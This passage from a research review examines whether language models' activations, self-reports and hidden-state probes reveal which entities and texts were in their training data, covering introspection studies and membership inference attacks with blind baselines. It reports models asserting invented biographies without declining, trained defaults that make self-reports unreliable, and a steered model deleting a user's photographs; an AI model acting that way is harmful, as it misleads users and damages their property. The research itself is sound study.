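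One method removes the keyword that most affects the model's choice and measures how its preferences change. Removing a misleading keyword often leads the model to the correct answer if its original answer was wrong, while removing the deciding clue tends to leave it unsure if the original was right. On questions where separate tests had shown that Llama 3.1 8B knew the necessary facts, a classifier using these changes reached an AUROC of 0.910. Detectors based on internal states scored 0.573 to 0.730, and measures of uncertainty scored 0.518 to 0.593.

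A strong association can favour a wrong answer as well as a right one, so its strength alone doesn't show whether the model is correct. In this experiment, masking a keyword changed the model's preference by about as much when its answer was correct (0.500) as when it was wrong (0.453).

### Why a poor truth detector can still detect exposure

A detector meant to measure exposure should give a high score to a false answer about a famous person, because the model's training data probably mentioned that person many times. The same score would be a mistake if the detector were meant to measure truth.

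In Cheang's data, page views separated correct answers from associated errors with an AUROC of 0.48, so the people in the two groups were about equally popular. If they also appeared about equally often in the model's training data, a perfect measure of exposure would score about 0.5 here. The weak results for associated errors are therefore not evidence against using familiarity to detect exposure, though page views are only a rough guide to how often someone appears in training data.

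Exposure can even cause the associations that lead to wrong answers. Tong and colleagues trained three models further on facts about pairs of invented people and varied how often a fact appeared with one person rather than the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more the fact increased the model's preference for the person it had appeared with more often. In Qwen2.5, their measure of this preference rose from 0.028 with equal exposure to 0.232 with the most uneven.

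To test whether a familiarity signal is evidence that a model saw a text in training, researchers need to label each text by whether it was in the training data, not by whether the model answers questions about it correctly. A false alarm is then a high score for a text that was not in the training data, and a miss is a low score for a text that was.

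## Do a model's words match its familiarity signal?

Any user can ask a model whether an entity or text appeared in its training data, while a familiarity probe requires access to the model's activations. The model's answer is good evidence only if it depends on what was in that data, and experiments on entities suggest that this dependence is weak.

### Asking Gemma 2 whether it knows an entity

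Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B questions of the form "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." They compared the scores that the readout assigned to the two possible answers:

margin = score of "Yes" − score of "No"

The margins were positive even for unknown entities, meaning that "Yes" was the more likely answer. Some of these answers may be defensible, because the "unknown" group can include names that appeared in the model's training data. But if the model answers "Yes" for both groups, a user can't tell the groups apart from its answers.

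A bias towards "Yes" can hide a difference in the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, the margin is 3 for a known film and 1 for an unknown one. "Yes" is e^margin times as likely as "No", so it is about 20 times as likely for the known film and 2.7 times for the unknown one. The model will probably write "Yes" for both, although the margins rank the films correctly. The AUROC of the margin would reveal the difference, because a bias that adds the same amount to every margin doesn't change the ranking.

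Ferrando and colleagues then steered the model at the last token of each name. Adding the latent for unknown entities to known names lowered the margin, and adding the latent for known entities to unknown names raised it. They describe the effect as slight and saw a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. The familiarity signal therefore has some influence on the model's answers about what it knows.

The same unknown-entity latent affected refusals much more, but in that experiment the team also steered the tokens after the question. The weak effect on "Yes" may therefore be partly due to which tokens the team steered.

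### How often do models decline without steering?

Users more often ask about an entity directly and take a refusal as a sign that the model doesn't recognize it. Brzezinka counted such refusals in the four Bielik models, whose activations separate well-known athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Each model gave five answers about each of the 126 well-known, obscure and invented athletes. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the 2,520 answers into direct assertions, refusals and hedged replies.

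The models refused twice and hedged once. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an invented athlete and the other about an obscure real athlete. Of the 840 answers about people who don't exist, at least 838 were direct assertions.

Brzezinka asked for answers in one sentence, which may discourage a model from declining, and did not try inviting the Bielik models to say when they were unsure. But the wording doesn't prevent refusals. Under the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the well-known ones.

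In his later study of four model families, Brzezinka repeated the count with athletes, writers, musicians and cities. The largest model in each family gave five answers about each of 240 real and 80 invented entities.

| Model | Refusals, real entities | Refusals, invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
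| Gemma-4-12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

These counts come from a search for typical refusal phrases. An earlier list of phrases missed both refusals in the Bielik study and wrongly flagged a song title, so the counts of zero may have missed a few refusals, but they are unlikely to have missed hundreds.

The three models that never declined were often wrong. A strict judge accepted most of Qwen3 14B's five answers for only 7 of the 240 real entities, and most of PLLuM 12B's for only 25. Yet the probes showed that all three models' activations contained information that could have supported a refusal.

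Gemma-4-12B did decline, but its refusals also depended on the kind of entity. It declined 58% of the time for real athletes, 64% for writers and 52% for musicians, but only 3% for cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Cities may also be easier to describe without knowing them, since a model can guess that a place with a Polish-sounding name is a town in Poland.

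Gemma's refusals distinguish invented names from real ones much less accurately than a probe of its activations does. Gemma refuses in 61.5% of its answers about invented entities and 44.4% of those about real ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59, compared with 0.871 for the probe. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the real entities are obscure, and declining to describe them is often the right response.

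The differences between model families suggest that a learned policy controls how the familiarity signal affects what a model says. Further training on Polish strengthened the link between familiarity and popularity in the PLLuM models, but even this did not make them decline to answer. It is still unknown why the signal is connected to refusals in one family and not in another.

Refusal counts are weaker evidence of whether a model explicitly claims to recognize something. The question "Who is this athlete?" presupposes that the athlete exists, and a model that replies with an invented biography implies that it knows the person but doesn't claim to have seen the name before. A model may also refuse to discuss a person it does recognize. The yes-or-no question tests the claim directly, although Ferrando's version is about what the model knows rather than what it saw in training.

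### What repeated answers reveal

A single confident answer can hide a lack of familiarity that becomes visible when the model answers several times. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka grouped each model's five answers about an athlete by meaning and calculated their semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all five answers mean the same thing and about 1.6 if all five differ in meaning. For the largest Bielik model, the average entropy was 0.26 for well-known athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.97 for invented ones.

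Entropy separated well-known from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83 across the four models. The models' words therefore contain some information about familiarity even when almost every answer is a direct assertion. But the probes separated the two groups almost perfectly before the model had written anything.

### Asking about a text

One could ask a model directly whether it saw a passage in training. Training changes the model's weights so that it predicts text better, but it doesn't create a list of documents the model can consult. The model might answer from a trace of the passage itself, from general knowledge that the passage is famous, or from a habit of saying yes or no to such questions. Its answer would be evidence about its training data only if it came from a trace of the passage.

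A fair test would use passages known to be in the training data and similar passages known not to be. Researchers would ask the model the same question about each passage and record both its written answer and the margin between "Yes" and "No". If the model tends to give the same written answer regardless of the passage, the margin would still show whether it has relevant information.

Researchers who can see only a model's output have mostly used the text it generates to infer whether it was trained on a passage, rather than asking the model. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) reviews several such methods. One of them, PETAL, measures how similar in meaning the model's predicted tokens are to the passage's actual tokens, then uses a second model to convert these similarities into estimated probabilities.

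### Interrogating a model about a person

Zhu and Yang test entities rather than passages. They count an entity as a member if the training data included information related to it. Their method borrows from police interviews, in which investigators compare a witness's answers to related questions. They give the model an entity's name and a list of clues, followed by "Who is" or "What is" and the name. For a basketball player, the clues might include a birthplace, a college and a team. Despite the paper's title, they don't ask the model whether it has seen the entity.

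They vary the questioning in five ways:

- changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is
- changing the order of the clues
- giving different random selections of the clues
- starting with only the name and adding one clue at a time
- replacing one clue at a time with an unrelated one

A separate program turns each answer into a vector and compares the vectors. For most of the strategies, a simple score is the average similarity over all pairs of answers:

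consistency = average of similarity(answer i, answer j) over all pairs i, j

Zhu and Yang compare a model's answers about a person because a model that has information about the person should repeat the same facts, while one that lacks it should invent something different each time. Fourteen answers give 91 pairs to compare, but when clues are added one at a time, they compare each answer only with the previous one.

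The pair tested OpenLLaMA 7B, a model trained only on a public dataset, so they could check which entities appeared in its training data. They took 1,000 people and 1,000 organizations from Wikipedia pages in that dataset and used the other names on each page as clues. They made non-members by joining half of one name to half of another and took each clue from a different page. The results below are for a random forest that uses the similarities between answers.

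| What changes between questions | AUROC, people | AUROC, organizations | Members found at 1% false alarms, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.962 | 0.885 | 59.0% |
| Order of clues | 0.970 | 0.877 | 26.5% |
| Selection of clues | 0.968 | 0.892 | 72.5% |
| Number of clues | 0.885 | 0.826 | 9.5% |
| One misleading clue | 0.943 | 0.801 | 10.5% |

Two strategies with nearly the same AUROC can differ greatly when false alarms have to be rare. Reordering the clues gives the highest AUROC for people but finds only about a quarter of the members at a 1% false alarm rate. Zhu and Yang suspect that reordering sometimes makes the model give a very different answer about a person it knows.

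The coherence of the clues is a serious alternative explanation for these results. A member's clues come from one Wikipedia page and fit together, while a non-member's clues come from unrelated pages. A model could give consistent answers about a member by combining the clues, even if the person was not in its training data. AUROC generally rises as the number of clues grows towards 20 for people and 25 for organizations. Zhu and Yang think that more clues help the model retrieve what it learned, but more clues also make it easier to tell a coherent list from a random one.

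Their test of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, shows that a model can infer the answer from the lists themselves. Qwen often wrote that the unrelated clues looked like a random assortment of names and dates. The best AUROC was 0.938, but the pair could not check the membership labels because Qwen's training data are secret.

The labels for OpenLLaMA also have a weakness. Zhu and Yang searched the public parts of the training data to make sure that a spliced name never appeared together with its clues. The non-members are new combinations of a name and clues, but the name alone could still have appeared in the data. A stronger test would use coherent clues about real people who became known after the model's training ended. If the model's answers about them were as consistent as its answers about members, the method would be measuring the quality of the clues.

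Zhu and Yang's formal argument also assumes that a model can't state facts about an entity missing from its training data unless the prompt contains them. They acknowledge that real models invent and guess facts, but expect inventions to change from one question to the next. The Bielik results suggest that this is often true, but a guess can also stay the same across questions if the model infers it from the name, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with surnames.

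### Can a model report on its own activations?

Researchers could better explain the gap between a model's familiarity signal and its verbal claims if they knew how much access the model has to its own activations. An accurate answer doesn't prove that it has access, since a model can correctly call itself a transformer just because it was trained to.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and the description must change if the state changes. The state must influence the description through the model's activations, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in the state, not simply turn the state into words. A familiarity signal that pushes the model towards "I don't know" could meet the first three conditions without meeting the fourth, which Lindsey tests only indirectly.

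He also notes that in Claude, the mechanism for judging whether an entity is known appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If so, a model can answer questions about its knowledge from a separate estimate, without checking what it can retrieve. This fits Claude's error about Karpathy's papers, where the name was familiar but the fact was missing. Even an accurate report of the familiarity signal would not show a user which facts the model can recall, let alone which texts it saw in training.

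To test introspection directly, Lindsey added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, a smaller share of answers (2 of 50) suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

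As a control, he also injected the vectors while the model answered unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, and they did not make it say yes more often. The same control would strengthen Ferrando's yes-or-no experiment by showing whether the familiarity latents change answers about an entity specifically or make "Yes" more likely for any question.

### A learned habit of answering no

Macar and colleagues traced how open models detect injected concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In Gemma 3 27B, features they call gates promote the answer "No" by default. Other features respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes". This circuit resembles the refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where known-entity features suppress a default refusal.

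The base version of Gemma 3 cannot tell whether a thought has been injected. It claimed to detect one in about 40% of trials, both with and without an injection. To see when the ability appears, the team tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the model claimed a detection 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it claimed a detection 9.8 points more often with an injection.

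Training can also teach a model to deny what it could otherwise report. When the team removed a direction for refusal from Gemma 3 27B, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that learning to refuse had taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states.

These experiments show that a model's "No" can come from a trained default even when its activations contain evidence for "Yes". They tested injected concepts, not familiarity, so they don't show that the same gates control answers about entities or texts. But a trained default could also make a model's answers about its training data unreliable, especially if its developer has trained it to answer such questions in a standard way.

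### Which activations can a model put into words?

Another possibility is that a model can report only a small part of what its activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for that part with a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The team averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

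J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later token) / ∂(vector at this token)

Multiplying an activation vector by J and applying the readout gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out what a model can generally put into words, not only what it is about to say in one context. The team calls the set of activation patterns built from a few of these word directions the J-space.

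Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. Claude can usually report what is in the J-space but is less able to report the rest of its internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

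One experiment shows that a model can use information it doesn't report. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when Claude had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

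Familiarity could work similarly. If most of the signal lies outside the J-space, it could change how a model retrieves facts or whether it declines, but have little effect on its answer to "Do you know this person?" This is only a hypothesis, since the study's published examples concern other kinds of information. The small effect of Ferrando's latents on the yes-or-no margin suggests that at least some of the signal reaches the answer.

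The lens could help researchers test this idea. They could check whether words such as "unknown" score highly at an unfamiliar name, then swap them for words such as "famous" and see whether refusals and yes-or-no answers change together. But a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the lens has directions only for single-token concepts and Gurnee and colleagues expect it to miss part of what a model can report.

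### A readable state that models do not name

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found a wide gap between open models' activations and what the models reported. He used a direction that earlier researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. He added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they answered neutral questions. He then asked the models whether anything had changed, and gave them five possible answers: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

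Steering can change what a model writes, so the model might guess its state by reading its previous answer. To control for this, Ferrara asked each question twice, once with steering active while the model reread the conversation and once with the same text but no steering. Only more accurate answers in the first version would suggest that the model has access to its activations.

The smaller models were tested on 12,960 pairs of trials, one with steering and one without, with pain, sadness or fear as the injected state. Only two pairs had a correct report with steering and an incorrect one without it. Qwen2.5 32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials. Keeping the direction active during the question and the answer made little difference. At about the strength used in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

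The activations still contained information about the injected state when the models answered. A linear probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. In Llama, a probe identified the injected state with 99.5% accuracy even at the last layer, immediately before the readout, but the scores did not favour "pain". The injected direction also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

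The models may have failed to name pain partly because the direction is mislabeled. When Ferrara asked the steered models to complete "I feel:", they often wrote words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. If the direction represents something closer to self-criticism, "pain" is not the right answer. A wrong label can't explain why the models also failed to report that anything had changed. The one clear exception was Llama, where steering at the highest strength increased such reports by 6.7 percentage points with one wording.

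Lindsey's and Ferrara's results differ partly because the studies used different models, directions and questions. Both studies also injected vectors, whereas familiarity arises naturally when a model reads a name. A model might have better access to a signal that its training has already connected to refusals. Training can also improve a model's reports. Ferrara taught the smaller models to name the injected states by training small sets of extra weights.

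Tests of familiarity need a version of Ferrara's comparison. A model may correctly say that it knows a celebrity or a famous speech by inferring that almost any model would, without using a trace from its own training. To check for this, researchers could ask a second model the same questions about texts that only the first was trained on. If both models' answers separated those texts from new ones equally well, the first model's "Yes" would show only that the texts look like something a model has probably seen.

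## Can hidden states show that a text was in the training data?

Disputes over training data usually concern one text, such as a news article, a book chapter or a set of exam questions. Membership tests try to determine whether a model was trained on that text. Most use the model's predictions, but some use its hidden states. Published scores for tests on hidden states range from barely above chance to almost perfect, and much of the spread comes from how researchers chose the non-members, the comparison texts that were not in the training data.

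### Tests based on predictions

The simplest test uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text was among them. But repetitive or formulaic writing also has a low loss, even if the model wasn't trained on it. A test called Min-K% therefore averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20%. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data, because a text outside it usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. In a made-up example, a model gives eight tokens of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.01. If training on the sentence raises those two to 0.1, the loss falls from 1.48 to 1.02, while the Min-K% score rises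 from −4.6 to −2.3.

In practice, the change is usually too small to detect. *LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.516 for the loss test and 0.517 for Min-K% on Wikipedia articles from the Pile, using a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters.

### How a membership probe works

A membership probe works like a probe for known entities, except that its labeled examples are whole texts. Researchers collect activations for texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be, train a probe at each layer, and apply the best one to texts of unknown status.

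The loss test reduces a text to one number, and the researcher only has to choose a cutoff. A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. This lets it find traces of training that the loss misses, but it can also learn differences in subject, date or style.

The first difficulty is labeling texts as in or out of the training data, since most developers don't publish that data. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, created their own labels. They collected texts from after a model's release, or had ChatGPT write similar ones, so that the model could not have seen them. They then trained a copy of the model on a randomly chosen half of the texts. Both halves came from the same source, so a probe could not use date or style to tell them apart.

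The team followed each text with a question about whether it was correct and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained the probe on the copy's activations, then applied it to the original model. The table gives AUROC for probes trained on real texts.

| Test set and model | Loss | Min-K% | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Pythia 2.8B | 0.639 | 0.627 | 0.698 |
| WikiMIA, OPT 6.7B | 0.630 | 0.632 | 0.681 |
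| ArxivMIA, TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 0.451 | 0.455 | 0.571 |
| ArxivMIA, OpenLLaMA 13B | 0.491 | 0.492 | 0.600 |

WikiMIA consists of excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from after the start of 2023. ArxivMIA consists of abstracts of scientific papers. Its members come from RedPajama, a public dataset on which both models were trained, and its non-members appeared in 2024. In both test sets, then, the members are older than the non-members, a difference that Liu and colleagues had kept out of the probe's training data. A direction that responds to familiar content could separate the old texts from the new ones even if the model had seen neither.

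They also ran a test without a date gap, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The probe scored 0.540 on questions from a benchmark that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 on questions from one that appeared twice. These scores were slightly better than the loss test's 0.480 and 0.499, but close to guessing.

*LUMIA* trains its probes on real members and non-members instead of using a specially trained copy of the model. For each layer, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens in a text and train a small neural network on the result. For most datasets, they used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, split 80/20 between training and testing. On WikiMIA, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.99, compared with roughly 0.7 for Liu's probe. The LUMIA probe could learn the difference in dates directly, because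 its training and test examples had the same date gap.

### When the date gives the answer away

Someone who knows how WikiMIA was built can classify some excerpts without running a language model, by extracting every date and calling the text a member if all the dates fall before 2023. In an invented example, this rule correctly classifies an excerpt about a regatta on 12 July 2014 as a member and one about a cycling race on 9 May 2023 as a non-member.

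Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this rule on the real excerpts. It found 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published attack with access to a model found 43.2% at the same false alarm rate. A classifier that used only the words in each excerpt found 94.7%.

A probe can learn the same rule, because the activations for a text contain information about the years it mentions. A probe that did so would fail on the cases that matter in a dispute. For example, an article written in 2024 about the 2014 regatta might contain only old dates, so the probe would classify it as a member even if the model was never trained on it.

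Das and colleagues built blind baselines for eight datasets in all, and every one did at least slightly better than the best published attack. Five of them show how many kinds of difference can reveal membership:

| Dataset | Difference between members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages from before 2017 or after the start of 2023 | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
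| BookMIA | Older books or books first published from 2023 on | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers | February or March 2023 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added to the site before or after February 2019 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Original English captions or machine translations | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |

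Meeus and colleagues assembled the scientific papers to try to remove the date problem. In an earlier dataset, they had compared papers from many years with papers from March 2023. Das and colleagues beat the best attack on that dataset by checking whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later. Meeus and colleagues then narrowed the gap to one month, but papers from March were still about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a major computer vision conference's paper template. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the conference's submission deadline was 8 March.

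Meeus and colleagues also built the Project Gutenberg set, limiting both groups to books originally published between 1850 and 1910. But the site had changed the information it adds at the start of each book, such as a web link that went from ending in ".htm" to ".html". Das's baseline used such details in the first 1,000 characters. With the formatting removed and only the book's own text left, the baseline still found 16.6% of members at a 1% false alarm rate.

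When a blind baseline scores higher than an attack, the attack may be getting its information from dates or formatting, and the dataset cannot rule this out. *LUMIA*'s score of 0.99 on WikiMIA is only slightly higher than the 0.987 that Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues list for a blind method. On another set of Wikipedia articles split by date, their probe scored 0.93 and the blind method about 0.80. That difference could come from membership, but Das and colleagues chose simple baselines and did not try to make them as strong as possible. A language model's activations also contain much more information about a text than word counts do, so they may be better for estimating the text's date.

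### Replacing the date problem with a style problem

One way to remove the date gap is to make non-members from texts of the same age. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, took August 2017 news stories from a collection they consider part of the training data of Pythia 2.8B and OPT 6.7B. They left half the stories unchanged as members and altered the other half to make non-members. In one version, a program translated the stories into French and back. In another, a small language model replaced 15% of the tokens. In a third, a different model rewrote each story.

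Their detector uses individual neurons in the MLP layers. A neuron counts as active if its output is above 1. The team ran the model on 100 members and 100 non-members and labeled neurons by how often they were active:

member neuron: share of members that activate it > 1.5 × share of non-members that activate it

Non-member neurons follow the reverse rule. A new text's score, averaged over the ten most informative layers, is

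score = share of member neurons it activates / share of non-member neurons it activates

For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of members and 30% of non-members is a member neuron, because 60% is more than 1.5 times 30%. A text that activates 40% of member neurons and 20% of non-member neurons scores 2, which suggests that it was in the training data.

| Non-members | AUROC, first model | AUROC, second model |
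|---|---|---|
| News translated into French and back | 0.924 | 0.921 |
| News with 15% of tokens replaced | 0.988 | 0.952 |
| News rewritten by a model | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| WikiMIA, newer pages | 0.758 | 0.716 |
| ArxivMIA, newer abstracts | 0.572 | 0.593 |

The models are Pythia 2.8B and OPT 6.7B for the news and WikiMIA, and TinyLLaMA 1.1B and OpenLLaMA 13B for ArxivMIA.

The scores on news are far higher than those on ArxivMIA, where humans wrote both groups. Tang and colleagues suggest that technical abstracts are harder to memorize. A simpler explanation is that a machine produced all of the non-members in the news sets and none of the members. A detector could reach 0.99 by recognizing awkward word choices or the rewriting model's typical style. The team compared their method with nine others, but all nine use a language model's predictions or activations, so none is a blind baseline.

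The LAION-MI captions show that this risk is real. The dataset's creators translated foreign captions into English for use as non-members, then selected captions that were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues still found that some original captions contained Russian letters or a special space character, which the translation program almost never produced.

When a news story from the training data is rewritten, the people, events and many of the phrases stay the same, so it is unclear whether the new version counts as the same text. A detector that could distinguish the two versions would provide strong evidence of memory for exact wording, but only if it did not use the style of the rewriting.

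### Random halves of the same collection

Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers randomly set aside part of a text collection before training. The two parts then have the same mix of dates, subjects and styles. The Pile has a test set chosen this way, and the developers of Pythia and GPT-Neo trained their models on the rest.

*LUMIA* and a newer method both use a benchmark built from the Pile, and they get very different results. Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, calculate a long list of statistics about how a model processes a text. For each token, they measure how much the vector h changes between one layer and the next:

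change = ‖h at the next layer − h at this layer‖

The method also measures the angle between the two vectors, how widely each attention head spreads its attention, and how confident the model's predictions would be at different layers. For Pythia 1B, this gives 2,085 numbers per text, about a third of them from attention. A random forest uses these numbers to predict whether the text was in the training data. The idea is that a model may process memorized text with smaller changes between layers and more concentrated attention.

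The table compares AUROC on four parts of the Pile. The first two columns are for Pythia 12B. The last two are for the method of Makhija and colleagues, applied to Pythia 6.9B and to LLaMA 7B, an early model from Meta.

| Part of the Pile | Loss | *LUMIA* | *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Pythia | *Neural Breadcrumbs*, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
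| Hacker News discussions | 0.512 | 0.584 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.770 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

*LUMIA*'s scores fall from 0.99 on WikiMIA to below 0.6 on every dataset here except code, where even the loss test does fairly well. Even these lower scores may be slightly too high, because choosing the best of several dozen layers can raise a chance-level score by a few hundredths. Makhija and colleagues conclude that models contain strong membership signals even when they don't show in the output. Their statistics include attention patterns and can capture combinations that are lost when activations are averaged, so a better score than *LUMIA*'s is plausible.

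The LLaMA column is a reason for doubt. Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately, so the Pile's division into training and test texts does not determine which texts LLaMA was trained on. If LLaMA was trained on about the same share of both groups, a perfect membership detector should score about 0.5. The score of 0.90 suggests that the texts themselves differ in a way the random forest can learn, perhaps in length or formatting. The main comparison does not include a blind baseline, which might have revealed such a difference.

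Two other findings are hard to interpret for the same reason. The model's confidence varied more on members than on non-members, though the team had expected it to be steadier. They suggest that the model recognizes certain points in a familiar text and becomes very confident there. They also tested the classifier on versions of the texts in which a language model had replaced about 15% of the words. For Pythia 1B and Wikipedia, the classifier labeled only 14.6% of the altered members as members. It may have been detecting exact wording, or the replacements may have made the texts look unnatural.

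The benchmark is not a purely random division either, because it excludes non-members that overlap too much with the training data. The table uses the mildest version of this filter, which allows up to 80% of a non-member's 13-token sequences to appear in the training data. A stricter version allows only up to 20% of its 7-token sequences. With the stricter filter, *LUMIA*'s score on medical papers rises from 0.58 to 0.98, and the loss test's rises from 0.506 to 0.780.

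Removing near-copies makes the labels more accurate, which should help a test that does detect membership. But it also leaves an unusual set of non-members. Ordinary medical papers share stock phrases such as "the results of this study suggest that", and a paper with few of them may differ from most members in subject or format. Some of the increase may therefore come from the filter rather than from better detection of membership.

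*AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns and reports large gains over methods based on output confidence. *Was My Data Used for Training?*, by Tan, Luan and colleagues, uses neural activations in open models. As with the attacks above, a high score for either signal is only as convincing as the comparison between members and non-members.

### Probes with a blind baseline

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) included two controls that most earlier studies lacked. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream at every layer and compared each probe with a blind baseline that used word frequencies and simple statistics about each text. They also retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and counted a probe as informative only if it beat the baseline and its shuffled version stayed at chance.

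| Model and texts | How members and non-members differ | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, Wikipedia | Before or after a cutoff date | 0.78 |
| Tülu 3, Aya instructions | Included in post-training or held out | 0.553 |
| Tülu 3, WildChat conversations | Included in post-training or held out | 0.605 |

Post-training includes the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model. Tülu 3's developers published its post-training data, so we know which texts were in it. Aya is a collection of instructions in many languages, and WildChat contains conversations between users and a chatbot.

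The probe on the Wikipedia set performed best around layer 20 and did substantially better than the blind baseline, so it probably did not rely only on obvious clues such as the year. But a word-frequency baseline treats a text as a list of words and learns their meaning only from the labeled examples. If one new article mentions a politician's resignation and another mentions the successor, the baseline may not connect them. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text how people and events relate, so a probe can use the model's activations to estimate when a text was written even if it contains no date.

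A membership probe could also use the entity signal to separate old articles from new ones, even if the hidden states held no trace of the articles themselves. Texts written after a model's training ended often mention people, works or facts that were absent from its training data. Ferrando's latents for unknown entities, for example, were often active on the titles of new songs.

Shuffling the labels cannot rule out that a probe is detecting a text's date instead of its membership in the training data. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection to both, so a probe that uses only the date will also fall to 0.5. A better check would be to train the same kind of probe on a second model whose training ended before either group of texts appeared. If that probe also separated the groups, the difference would have to come from the texts.

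The Tülu 3 results are better evidence because no cutoff date separates the two groups. Each comparison also uses texts from a single collection, although the selection of texts for training could still have introduced differences. Post-training data comes near the end of training, so traces of those texts should have had less time to fade than traces of an old Wikipedia page. If the 0.78 came mainly from memory of exact texts, the scores here might be similar. They are much lower, which suggests that a large part of the 0.78 comes from the difference in dates, though the models and kinds of text also differ.

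Even the higher of the two Tülu 3 scores is too low to show reliably whether a particular text was in the training data. If the probe's outputs for members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members would find only about 2.6% of members. Both scores came from the second-to-last layer, and both were lower at the last layer.

Dai and colleagues also tried a probe on a model they had trained on a known set of mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC was at most 0.55 at any layer, while the ordinary loss test reached 0.61. Each run had only 32 members and 32 non-members, so a probe trained on more examples might do better.

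## How much does one document change a model, and is that enough for a verdict?

When probes score low on randomly divided texts, they may be missing a trace that training left, or training may have left too little to find. Studies in which researchers know how often a model was trained on each text can help to tell these apart. The two main studies measure how well a model predicts a text and do not examine the model's activations. But the size of the change matters for probes too, since a probe cannot detect a trace that training did not leave.

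### One sentence, two models

Some sentences are easier to predict than others, regardless of what a model was trained on. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Arman Nik Khah reduced the effect of this difference by giving the same sentence to two models with different training data, OLMo 2 and Pythia. A public index of both datasets shows how many exact copies of a sentence each contains.

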